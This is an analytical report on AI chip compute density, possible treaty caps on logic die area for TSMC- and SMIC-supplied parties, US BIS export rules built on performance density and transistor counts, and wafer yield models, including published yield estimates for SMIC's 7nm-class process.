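Three chips in the first table come from TSMC's 7nm family: Nvidia's A100 at 0.38, the first Ascend 910 at 0.56 and Biren's BR100 at 0.95. The Ascend 910 uses N7+, a slightly denser variant, and its separate input/output die accounts for much of its lead over the A100. Neither factor explains the BR100's compute density, which is 2.5 times the A100's. That gap is larger than the one between the H100 and the 910C, even though the BR100 has no node advantage over the A100. The BR100 figure is based on a rate that Biren announced, not on an independent test.

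The A100 is a general-purpose processor, with hardware for 64-bit scientific calculations and control circuits that make it easy to program for many tasks. A chip designed for neural networks can leave much of this out. Liao, presenting Huawei's core design at the Hot Chips conference, compared it with a graphics processor core that had a matrix unit, scaling both areas to a common 12nm process. The graphics core did 1.7 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 5.2 square millimetres, and Huawei's core did 8 trillion in 13.2, or 1.85 times as many per square millimetre. The comparison was Huawei's own and favoured its product, but some advantage in density is believable.

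A chip made on a denser node can deliver less compute per square millimetre than one made on an older node. AMD's MI250X, which TSMC makes on N6, reaches 383 TFLOPS from two dies of about 724 square millimetres each, or 0.26 TFLOPS per square millimetre. The 910C delivers more than twice that on a less dense process. AMD built the MI250X largely for supercomputers that need 64-bit arithmetic.

Chips with identical dies can also differ in speed. The three grades of the Ascend 950 use the same dies, but the top grade is 29% faster than the bottom one because fewer of its cores are switched off. An inspector measuring die area could not tell the grades apart.

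### One million square millimetres each

Suppose that an agreement lets each of two parties make one million square millimetres of logic die a year for AI chips. This is a small, convenient number, equal to the area of about 14 wafers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes a data centre that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is planning around at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Those chips would use about 128 million square millimetres. The totals below grow in proportion to the cap, so the ratios hold for a cap of any size.

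One party buys from TSMC and the other from SMIC. The calculation leaves out packaging losses and uses the top grade of the Ascend 950 at its full rating, which favours the party supplied by SMIC. The last row scales the same chip's compute by the ratio of the projected density of SMIC's N+4 to that of N+3, 137.8 to 113.4.

| Party and chip | Process | Packages from one million mm² | Total, thousand TFLOPS | H100-equivalents | Share of the Rubin total |
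|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC party, Rubin | N3P | 625 | 2,500 | 2,528 | 100% |
| TSMC party, B200 | 5nm family | 625 | 1,406 | 1,422 | 56% |
| SMIC party, Ascend 910C | N+2 | 751 | 563 | 570 | 23% |
| SMIC party, Ascend 950 | N+3 | 1,250 | 684 | 691 | 27% |
| SMIC party, projected chip | N+4 | 1,250 | 831 | 840 | 33% |

With 2026's best chips, the party supplied by TSMC gets 3.7 times as much compute as the other party from the same area. If the other party is still using the 910C, the ratio is 4.4. Moving to N+4 would lower the ratio to 3.0, but only if every part of the chip shrank as much as the logic and the clock speed stayed the same. Neither happened in earlier steps. If Huawei sold only the slowest grade of the 950, one million square millimetres would yield 537 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than with the older 910C.

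Sixteen-bit rates also understate the difference for much of today's AI work, which uses narrower numbers. Tom's Hardware lists 17,500 TFLOPS for Rubin at 8 bits, while the Ascend 950's top grade reaches 1,034. Per square millimetre, Rubin is about 8.5 times as fast at 8 bits, and the ratio is similar at 4 bits. For models run in 8-bit arithmetic, an equal area cap would therefore be more than twice as unequal as the 16-bit comparison suggests.

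The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory stacks. Rubin's bandwidth is 22 terabytes a second and the 950DT's is 4. Per square millimetre of logic, that is 13.8 and 5.0 gigabytes a second, a ratio of 2.8. Bandwidth matters when a model is writing its answer one token at a time, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data.

### Whether equal area is unfair, and to whom

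The party supplied by SMIC can object that an equal area cap gives its rival between 3.7 and 8.5 times as much compute and lets the rival keep improving. Nvidia's compute density rose 6.6-fold from the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026. Huawei's rose by only about a fifth from the first Ascend 910 in 2019 to the top grade of the 950 in 2026, because US restrictions cut off its access to TSMC during that period. A freeze on area in 2020 would have nearly frozen Huawei's compute while allowing Nvidia's to grow several-fold.

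An area cap would also constrain Huawei's plans. Huawei intends to double performance per chip with the Ascend 960 and double it again with the 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects the process to improve density by only about 20% over that period, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Under a cap, a 960 with twice the compute and twice the area of a 950 would not increase total compute.

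However, this argument compares the cap with equal compute, and the parties are far from equal now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000. If nearly all of Nvidia's chips have two dies of about 800 square millimetres, they contain about 9.4 billion square millimetres of logic. Huawei's estimated mix of 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs contains about 1.4 billion. Nvidia's 26-fold lead in compute therefore comes from having 6.6 times the area and about 4 times the compute per unit of area.

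An equal cap removes the first factor if it is low enough to bind. At 1.4 billion square millimetres for each party, Huawei could carry on as before, while Nvidia would have to cut production by 85%. Nvidia would still make about four times as much compute as Huawei, down from 26 times. The cap favours the party with denser nodes if the standard is equal compute, but heavily favours the other party if the standard is what each would have had without an agreement. A Chinese negotiator would surely argue from equality, and a US negotiator from what each would have had without an agreement. A cap of ten billion square millimetres would bind neither party, so the present ratio would stand.

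Memory supply, rather than logic area, may be what limits the SMIC party. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China's main memory maker, CXMT, could supply about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Output could pass five million if there were memory for every logic die SMIC could make. In trade talks, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM and not for lithography machines, which fits this account. SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month come to roughly 51 billion square millimetres a year. Huawei's 1.4 billion is less than 3% of that, and some of its dies came from TSMC. Failed dies, wafer edges and phone chips account for part of the difference, but they still leave a lot of spare area.

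A cap somewhat above Huawei's present output would therefore restrain Nvidia immediately but would not restrain Huawei until memory stopped being scarce. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, compared with Chinese-made memory alone, and that the weakness of Huawei's chips will then become a more important limit. Huawei can also do without HBM to some extent. It plans to ship 750,000 of the 950PR, a version that probably uses slower and more plentiful memory.

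Poor yield uses up a party's allowance only if the cap counts wafers or failed dies, but it also affects which chips the party can make. Huawei went from two dies of 666 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, likely because large dies on SMIC's process fail too often, Epoch AI thinks.

The parties could agree on unequal caps. To match one million square millimetres of Rubin at 16 bits, the SMIC party would need 3.7 million square millimetres of Ascend 950. An allowance based only on transistor density would be about two million, because Epoch AI estimates that N3P is about twice as dense as N+3. That would leave the SMIC party with about 55% of its rival's compute. The parties would have to make a political decision about whether the caps should offset an advantage in chip design as well as one in manufacturing.

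Any fixed ratio would also go out of date quickly. The B200, which appeared in late 2024, has about 2.5 times the compute density of the 910C, and Rubin has 3.7 times that of the 950. Parties that fixed the ratio in 2024 would have needed to raise it by about half within two years. Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, should arrive in 2028 on a TSMC process that is again about twice as dense as SMIC's best, and it will reportedly stack two layers of logic.

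### What chipmakers would do under a cap

Chipmakers today are limited by cost, electricity, memory and their share of a foundry's capacity. An area cap makes square millimetres the scarce resource and changes which designs are worth making.

An equal area cap raises the value of a denser node at almost any price per wafer, because a denser node lets a maker fit more into the same area. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on N+3, has nearly the same area as its predecessor on N+2 but has an extra processor core, more graphics and neural-network cores, and larger caches. The cap would give a party without EUV machines a reason to accept the extra steps and lower throughput of N+4, since neither counts against its area allowance, so an agreement meant to slow AI would reward progress in chipmaking.

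Designers would also move everything except arithmetic off the dies that count toward the cap. Nvidia is already doing some of this for commercial reasons. It has moved Rubin's input/output circuits to separate dies, and it plans to move some of the circuits that control memory into the bottom layer of each HBM stack, which it claims will free 25% more of the compute die. If the cap covers only logic dies, both changes make room for more arithmetic within the same capped area, so a treaty would have to define a logic die carefully.

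Cutting on-chip memory is an obvious way to fit more compute into a given area. Google's eighth-generation TPUs come in two versions on the same TSMC process family, the 8i for running models and the 8t for training them. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that the 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory and a 4-bit rate of 10,100 TFLOPS. The 8t reaches 12,600 with what heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes as a single compute die. Nvidia announced a similar variant, the Rubin CPX. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, it does 20,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits on one die with little memory bandwidth, while the standard Rubin was then rated at 33,300 on two dies, or about 16,700 per die.

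A chip with more arithmetic units and less on-chip memory would have a higher peak and so look better by the measures in most treaties, but it would often do less useful work than its peak implied. *SGEMM-cube* calculates that an H100 has to do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches from HBM to keep its arithmetic units busy, and that the figure for an A100 is 153. On-chip memory lets a chip reuse data without fetching it again, so having less of it would be worst for a party already short of HBM.

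Raising the clock speed adds compute without adding silicon. Rubin reportedly runs at 2.38 GHz, 25% faster than Blackwell's 1.90 GHz, according to *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean engineering analysis posted by a user on valley.town. XPU.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU* infers that Google took the opposite approach with Ironwood, running it at about 1.1 GHz, compared with 1.75 GHz for an earlier TPU, and getting its speed from much larger arrays of multiply-add units. If area became scarce, the owner of such a chip could run it faster, given enough power and cooling.

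Electricity is often the tightest limit on data centre operators today, which encourages them to install more processors and run each one at a more efficient speed. NVIDIA advertises software that lets them fit up to 40% more processors within the same power budget this way. An area cap would reverse the incentive, so operators would install fewer processors and run them faster. Tom's Hardware observes that energy is abundant in China but advanced silicon is not, so the party supplied by SMIC might have more spare electricity for higher clock speeds, even though its chips need more power for each operation.

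Narrower number formats can also increase the compute available from a fixed area. At 4 bits, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell. According to the valley.town analysis, this comes from 1.4 times as many processor blocks, twice the work per block in each cycle and a 25% faster clock. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is about what the extra blocks and faster clock alone would provide. Nvidia evidently devoted much of its new silicon to narrow formats. An inspector who tracked area and 16-bit rates would miss about half of the increase in 4-bit speed.

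A cap would also affect programmability and waste. Huawei used some of the Ascend 950's die area to support the programming model that Nvidia's software uses, even while it was shrinking the dies. That choice would be harder to justify if each square millimetre came out of a national allowance. A die with only 28 working cores would also use as much of the allowance as one with 36. If the cap applied to chips sold, Huawei would have a reason to discard the weaker dies and fill its quota with the best ones. This would raise compute per counted square millimetre by up to 29% without changing the process or the design.

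## Adjusting area for the process node, and the precedents in US export rules

A fixed ratio between two parties' caps goes out of date whenever one of them adopts a new process. An agreement could instead adjust the area of every die for the process that made it, which gives a node-weighted area:

node-weighted area = die area × (transistor density of the die's node / transistor density of a reference node)

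If TSMC's N5 is the reference, a square millimetre of N5 counts as 1, one of SMIC's N+3 as 0.82, one of SMIC's N+2 as about 0.68, and one of TSMC's densest 3nm cells as 1.56. A party that moves to a denser process therefore uses up its allowance faster.

Huawei's Ascend 950, made on N+3, and Nvidia's H100, from TSMC's 5nm family, have almost the same area of logic.

| | Ascend 950, top grade | H100 |
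|---|---|---|
| Measured logic area, mm² | about 800 | 814 |
| Weight of the process | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Node-weighted area, mm² | 659 | 814 |
| Dense 16-bit TFLOPS | 547 | 989 |
| TFLOPS per measured mm² | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| TFLOPS per node-weighted mm² | 0.83 | 1.21 |

Under a cap of one million node-weighted square millimetres, the party supplied by SMIC could make 1,517 Ascend 950s, up from 1,250 under a plain area cap of the same size. The other party could make 1,229 H100s under either cap. The H100s would provide 46% more total compute than the Ascend 950s under the node-weighted cap, compared with 78% more under the plain cap.

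### What the weight misses and what it requires

The remaining 46% comes from design and clock speed, which the weight doesn't reflect. Nvidia's A100 and Biren's BR100 are both made on TSMC 7nm-family processes and would have the same weight, although the BR100's rated compute density is 2.5 times the A100's.

Weighting also assumes that compute rises in proportion to transistor density. When Huawei moved from N+2 to N+3, density rose by about 22%, but matrix compute per square millimetre rose by only about 8% because clock speed fell. Under a weighted cap, Huawei would have got about 11% less compute from each unit of its allowance after the move. Weighting therefore weakens the incentive that a plain cap creates to develop denser processes, which is an advantage if the agreement is meant to slow AI down. Some incentive would remain, because a newer process would still save electricity.

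On-chip memory causes a different problem because it shrinks less than logic. TSMC's SRAM cell has the same area on N5 and N3, but each square millimetre of the densest 3nm process would use 56% more of the allowance than a square millimetre of N5. A designer could therefore use 36% less of the allowance for the same number of bits by moving the memory to a separate N5 die.

Unlike a plain cap, a weighted cap also requires inspectors to know which process made each die, and the parties to agree on that process's density. Each party would gain by understating the density of its own process and overstating its rival's. For example, a cap of one million node-weighted square millimetres would allow about 1,110 Ascend 910Cs if N+2 has 93 million transistors per square millimetre, and about 1,325 if it has 78 million. Public measurements do not establish which density is correct.

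The parties could reduce such disputes by writing the Bohr formula into the agreement and applying it to cells that a joint laboratory measures on a sample die. They would still have to choose which cells to measure, because N5 offers both short cells with a density of 137.6 and taller, faster ones with a density of about 92. Using the densest cells is simple and hard to manipulate, but it overstates the adjusted area of fast chips, which use the taller cells. The parties would also need to add each new process to the list before its chips went into production, when the only public figures may be leaks.

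### Performance density: area as the divisor

The US government already uses die area in its export rules, in two different ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which chips a seller needs a licence to export. It began controlling AI chips in October 2022 and then learned that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as those inside. Its response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and introduced a measure called performance density:

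performance density = total processing performance (TPP) / applicable die area

TPP is a chip's rate in trillions of operations per second (a multiply-and-add counts as two) multiplied by the bits in each operation. BIS adds it up over all the chip's processing units, using the dense rate and whichever number format gives the highest result. BIS's later *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full definitions. Applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies whose process uses "a non-planar transistor architecture". Non-planar transistors use fins or newer structures instead of the flat design of older processes. All the SMIC and TSMC processes compared so far are non-planar.

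BIS sorts data centre chips into an upper and a lower category:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower |

Sellers of data centre chips in the lower category may qualify for a licence exception that is not available for chips in the upper category. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

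Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Dividing that by its die area of 826 square millimetres gives a performance density of 6.04. The A100 exceeds the upper limit on total performance by 4% and the upper limit on performance density by 2%.

If Nvidia switched off enough of the chip to bring its TPP down to 4,700, the chip's performance density would be 5.69, which would put it in the lower category. A chip with the same TPP on a 700-square-millimetre die would have a density of 6.71 and stay in the upper category. At that TPP, a chip would need more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon to fall outside both categories, which is over three times the reticle limit.

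A larger die therefore makes the US limit easier to meet, but uses up more of the allowance under an area cap. The density test makes sense in a rule about individual chips because, if BIS limited only total performance, a maker could divide one powerful chip into several small ones and sell them to the same buyer. The density test still covers efficient small chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

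In the US formula, excluding planar dies stops a maker from lowering its performance density by adding cheap silicon from an old process. Under an area cap, makers would want as many dies as possible left out, so the same exclusion would give them a loophole, though a small one because planar transistors are much less dense than non-planar ones.

Performance density does little to account for the difference between nodes. At 16 bits, the upper threshold of 5.92 corresponds to 0.37 TFLOPS per square millimetre. The A100, at 0.38, has the lowest compute density of the ten chips compared earlier, so all ten exceed the threshold, including those from SMIC. BIS also uses the highest computing rate that the manufacturer has published, which helps little if the designer is trying to disguise the chip.

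### The foundry rule: area multiplied by density

A foundry that makes a disguised chip may be unable to tell what the chip can do. In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was not enough.

Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the controlled level of performance, and the warning sign gave foundries no guidance about them. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it with other dies to exceed the performance threshold. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might have a contract that barred it from analysing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design file. BIS added that the risk was "not hypothetical", since Chinese companies had used intermediaries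 and shell companies to get around the controls. Shortly before, TSMC-made dies had been found in Huawei's Ascend chips after an order from Sophgo.

BIS therefore turned to properties of the silicon. It described the process node as "immediately verifiable by the foundry". A foundry knows which process it is running, whatever the customer says about the chip. BIS described the transistor count as verifiable if the foundry and the packaging company talk to each other.

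The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS uses a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap to define the node. The transistor test is more robust because an inspector can check for fins under a microscope, whereas a node name can't be checked that way.

Two definitions set out the calculation:

- The *approximated transistor count* of a die is its transistor density multiplied by its area in square millimetres. Transistor density means "the number of transistors that can be fabricated per square millimeter" on the node used for that die.
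- The *aggregated approximated transistor count* is the sum of these counts for every logic die in the final package that was made at the 16/14nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors.

For a given reference node, the approximated transistor count is proportional to node-weighted area. A 200-square-millimetre die on N5 has an approximated count of 27.5 billion transistors. Two such dies in one package have an aggregated count of 55 billion, although each die is small for an AI chip.

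BIS presumes that every chip covered by the rule is a data centre chip in the upper category. The presumption applies when a foundry or an outside packaging company wants to export the chip. The exporter can overcome it in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised states the chip's TPP and performance density, and they fall outside the upper category. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel. Authorised designers had to have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries and could have no parent company based in China.
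- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the aggregated count is below the limit.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, although the memory dies are not counted because they are not logic. The higher limits presumably allow for growth in ordinary processors, which seldom use HBM.

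Dividing each limit by a node's density gives the largest total logic area a package may contain. The area limits in this table use the Bohr densities given earlier. N+3 is included only for comparison, because the rule covers foundries that make chips for export under US jurisdiction.

| Process | Area at 30 billion, mm² | Area at 35 billion, mm² | Area at 40 billion, mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 331 | 386 | 442 |
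| SMIC N+3 | 265 | 309 | 353 |
| TSMC N5 | 218 | 254 | 291 |
| TSMC N3E, densest cells | 140 | 163 | 186 |
| TSMC N2 | 127 | 148 | 169 |

BIS does not specify a formula for transistor density, such as Bohr's, so these areas depend on which density figure a foundry uses. With the discredited figure of 171 million transistors per square millimetre that analysts once derived for N5, the area at 30 billion transistors would be 175 square millimetres instead of 218.

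BIS acknowledges that multiplying density by area may greatly overstate a chip's transistor count. For the H100, the formula gives 112 billion, while Nvidia's published count is 80 billion. An overestimate is safe because a die that passes with an inflated count would also pass with the true one. In borderline cases, a foundry or packaging company may instead use standard design software to estimate the number of transistors from the layout file. Under that method, an N5 chip with as many transistors per square millimetre as the H100 could have about 305 square millimetres of logic and stay under 30 billion transistors. A treaty could offer the same choice, with a simple formula for most dies and a detailed count for makers willing to open their layout files.

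The rule shows how easy it is to make mistakes when drafting such limits. It gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit for packages without HBM would return to 30 billion transistors that year. One paragraph also applies the presumption to packages "below" the limits, while BIS's explanation uses "exceeding". BIS reprinted the text in February 2025 to correct a different mistake but changed neither of these provisions.

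The foundry rule is closer to node-weighted area than any published treaty proposal, but it works under easier conditions. BIS relies on a foundry to check its customers, and the foundry has a reason to cooperate because it could otherwise break US law. In a treaty, the foundry may belong to the inspected party, which would know its own process just as well but might have a motive to misreport it. BIS also uses the transistor count only when it does not trust the designer enough to accept a performance figure.

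### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the main trade body for US chipmakers, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. On N5, a chip with 10 billion transistors has a die of about 73 square millimetres. The association offered a narrower exemption if BIS was worried about small dies with HBM or fast connections to other dies. Under a treaty limit on total area, even the narrower exemption would be risky unless inspectors could confirm that no one later joined the small dies together.

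The association also asked BIS to exempt wafers that carry several customers' designs, which foundries use to make prototypes cheaply. A batch usually yields a few hundred dies of each design, too few to matter for AI. If BIS wouldn't exempt these wafers entirely, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. It requested another exemption for chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process. An area cap would need similar exemptions to avoid counting silicon that never becomes part of an AI system.

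The association also pointed out that a foundry must have an approved packaging company's attestation about the final package before shipping that company a wafer. The package does not exist yet, so the attestation can only describe a plan. Any treaty that counted silicon at the fab but set its limit per package would have the same problem. A limit on total die area avoids it, because each die's area and process are fixed by the time it leaves the fab.

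Designers add non-working "dummy" transistors to keep the density of structures even across the die, which helps with etching and polishing. The association wanted BIS to exclude them from the count. BIS tells companies that count from the layout file to include "both active and passive" transistors but does not say whether dummies are passive. The simple method of multiplying density by area avoids the question because the number of dummies does not affect the result.

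### Where the rules stood in late 2026

BIS still uses performance density to define controlled chips, but not in its new policy on sales to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers licences for China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits. So does the H100, which has a TPP of 15,824 and a performance density of 19.4, more than three times the upper threshold for that measure. Die area can therefore affect whether a chip needs a licence, but not whether it meets these limits.

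The January 2026 policy also shows an alternative to measuring silicon. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before export to confirm the chip's performance. These tests depend less on the maker's claims, but they require working chips, so they come too late to limit what a factory produces.

The foundry rule was also still in force. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After the deadline, a designer that qualifies and has applied counts as authorised for only 180 days.

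A larger change took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the presumption but narrowed the ways to overcome it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. BIS also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had stopped enforcing that May. Licence requirements for the most capable chips now focus on countries of concern, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

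The South Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the foundry changes close both routes based on transistor counts to designers located in any of those countries, or with an ultimate parent based there. That leaves them only the route for approved or authorised designers. BIS wanted to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into designs that each stayed under the transistor limit and ordering them from foundries in South Korea and Taiwan.

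BIS has therefore stopped relying on silicon counts for the customers it trusts least. It was addressing a weakness of per-package limits, which give designers a reason to divide a large chip into smaller ones. A cap on a party's total node-weighted area would avoid this, because two half-sized dies would count the same as one whole die. But it would depend on inspectors finding all the dies.

For data centres, BIS measures computing performance rather than the amount of silicon. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 758 H100s. BIS can use a computing rate for data centres because it already knows which chips they have. Transistor counts are still useful at an earlier stage, when the chip is still a die and nobody outside the design company can confirm its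 performance.

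## From wafer starts to working dies

A transistor count or a node weight describes a single die, but foundries process whole wafers. The number of working dies per wafer depends on die size and on how clean and well controlled the process is. SMIC and TSMC appear to differ widely in this number, so the choice between capping wafers and capping working dies would affect their customers very differently.

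### Where the silicon goes

The first losses are whole wafers. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman 2014, university lecture notes) separates line yield, the share of wafers that survive the fab, from die yield, the share of working dies on those wafers. A fab loses wafers to rough handling and to processing mistakes, such as a skipped step or the wrong recipe. It finds most of the mistakes through inspections during processing and an electrical test just before the wafer leaves the fab.

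The next loss occurs at the wafer's edge. Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some dies along the edge are incomplete. The outermost few millimetres are also unusable; Epoch AI assumes 3 millimetres all round. Complete dies near the edge fail more often too, because fabs control the thickness of deposited films less well there. Leachman and a colleague surveyed five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003 and found that edge loss was the largest of the losses that follow a pattern.

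Tiny defects kill other dies more or less at random. A particle can short two wires together, and a pinhole can ruin an insulating layer. The testers who probe the finished wafer record on a map which dies pass and at what grade. Packaging then destroys some of the dies that passed, because a failed package usually takes its logic dies and memory with it. Some makers finally run the finished chips under stress for a time, known as burn-in, to expose early failures. WikiChip's *Yield* multiplies the four stages together:

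overall yield = wafer yield × die yield × assembly yield × burn-in yield

Die yield is usually the smallest of these factors for a large AI chip, and it is the one that varies most between foundries.

### How many dies fit, and how many work

*SIAM* (2021), a study of chip design, uses a common approximation for the number of complete dies on a wafer:

N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here N is the number of complete dies, d is the usable wafer diameter in millimetres, and A is the die area in square millimetres. The first term divides the usable wafer area by the die area. The second term estimates the number of incomplete dies around the rim by dividing the circumference of the usable area by the diagonal of a square die.

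A 300-millimetre wafer with a 3-millimetre edge loss has a usable diameter of 294 millimetres. Dividing its usable area by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres gives 83.4 dies. Subtracting an estimated 22.9 for partial dies at the edge leaves about 60 complete dies.

The simplest estimate of how many work is the Poisson formula:

Y = e^(−D₀A)

Y is the share of dies with no defect, D₀ is the defect density in defects per square centimetre, A is now the die area in square centimetres, and e is about 2.718. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the formula's assumptions: every defect is a point and causes a fault, and defects fall independently of one another.

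At an illustrative defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, an H100-sized die has an average of 0.814 defects. The formula gives a yield of 44%, or about 27 flawless dies out of 60. Tripling the defect density to 0.3 raises the average to 2.44 defects and cuts the yield to 8.7%, or about 5 flawless dies.

Real defects tend to cluster. Several may land on one die that would have failed anyway, which leaves other dies clean, so the Poisson formula underestimates the yield of large dies. Murphy, of Bell Labs, allowed for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place. If it ranges from zero to 2D₀ and values near D₀ are the most common, the average yield is:

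Y = [(1 − e^(−D₀A)) / (D₀A)]²

Murphy's formula gives 28 flawless dies at the lower defect density and 8 at the higher one.

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses a more flexible formula called the negative binomial:

Y = (1 + D₀A/α)^(−α)

A low value of the extra parameter α means that defects are strongly clustered. Leachman notes that an α of about 5 gives nearly the same results as Murphy's formula. With an α of 1, the wafer would have 33 flawless dies at the lower defect density and 17 at the higher.

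At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the three formulas give 5, 8 and 17 flawless dies from the same wafer. Horton (1998) writes in *Modeling the yield of mixed-technology die* that the negative binomial works poorly for chips that mix different types of circuitry, as AI chips do. A wafer count and a published defect density are therefore not enough to reliably calculate how many working dies a party to an agreement produces. The agreement would need test results, or it would have to count something other than working dies.

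### Dies with faults, and smaller dies

A die with defects can still be useful. Memory makers have long built in spare blocks, and Ramadan's *Redundancy Yield Model for SRAMS* describes an Intel model of how many extra good dies a wafer yields when a spare can replace a defective block. The same approach suits AI chips because much of the die consists of identical cores. The maker includes more cores than it promises the buyer and switches off the faulty ones.

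Suppose that half of the 814-square-millimetre die consists of 36 identical cores, and that the maker sells any die with at least 32 working cores and no fault in the other half. The yield of sellable dies is then:

sellable yield = (chance of no defect in the other half) × (chance that no more than 4 of the 36 cores fail)

The second factor is above 99% at both defect densities, so nearly all the defects that matter are in the other half. The maker can sell about 40 dies per wafer at the lower defect density and 18 at the higher one. Salvage raises the cleaner factory's output by half and more than triples the other's, so the cleaner factory's lead falls from about five to one to a little over two to one. However, a die with 32 working cores does 11% less arithmetic than one with all 36.

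Smaller dies have a similar effect. They fit the round wafer better, and each defect ruins less silicon. The table below uses the Poisson formula to compare the original die with one half its size. The smaller die has 18 cores, and at least 16 must work.

| | 814 mm² die | 407 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dies per wafer | 60 | 134 |
| Flawless at 0.1 defects per cm² | 27 | 89 |
| Sellable at 0.1 | 40 | 109 |
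| Flawless at 0.3 | 5 | 40 |
| Sellable at 0.3 | 18 | 71 |
| Sellable area per wafer at 0.1, mm² | 32,500 | 44,400 |
| Sellable area per wafer at 0.3, mm² | 14,300 | 29,000 |

Halving the die size doubles the sellable silicon per wafer at the higher defect density, but adds only about 37% at the lower one. With small dies and salvage, the lower-defect factory's lead shrinks to about 1.5 to one. The maker then has to join two small dies to match one large one, and loses some dies in packaging.

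A party with poor yield can therefore make up for much of its disadvantage through design. Huawei's move from 666-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C to dies of about 400 square millimetres in the 950 fits this pattern.

### Published yields for SMIC and TSMC

Bank analysts and unnamed industry sources give conflicting yield estimates for SMIC's 7nm-class process. The highest estimate for 2025 comes from a *Financial Times* report that February. According to Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, the report put the 910C's yield at nearly 40%, which made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and gave Huawei's target as 60%. TechPowerUp notes that the yield was 20% a year earlier.

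Two banks gave lower yield estimates for the same year. Mizuho estimated about 30% for SMIC's Ascend 910 production, according to Wccftech. Morgan Stanley expected 30% for the 910B by the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, also uses SMIC's N+2, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for its largest dies.

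Other reports describe the same problem without giving a percentage. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis called SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor and blamed an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies. It added that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers because smaller phone processors made better business sense. Dolphin Research's *SMIC* (2026), a February investor note, attributes a weaker profit margin mainly to low yield on the most advanced process but offers no evidence.

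Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a working die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses an earlier Korean report on the 910B. Some automatic translators rendered the report's key phrase as saying that four out of five processors were unusable, and others that four out of five had defects. In the second case, Huawei could still sell many of them with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware doubted that the usable share could be as low as 20%, because production would then make no financial sense. Cambricon's 20% is also ambiguous, since it excludes dies that missed a speed or voltage target but might still work in a cheaper product.

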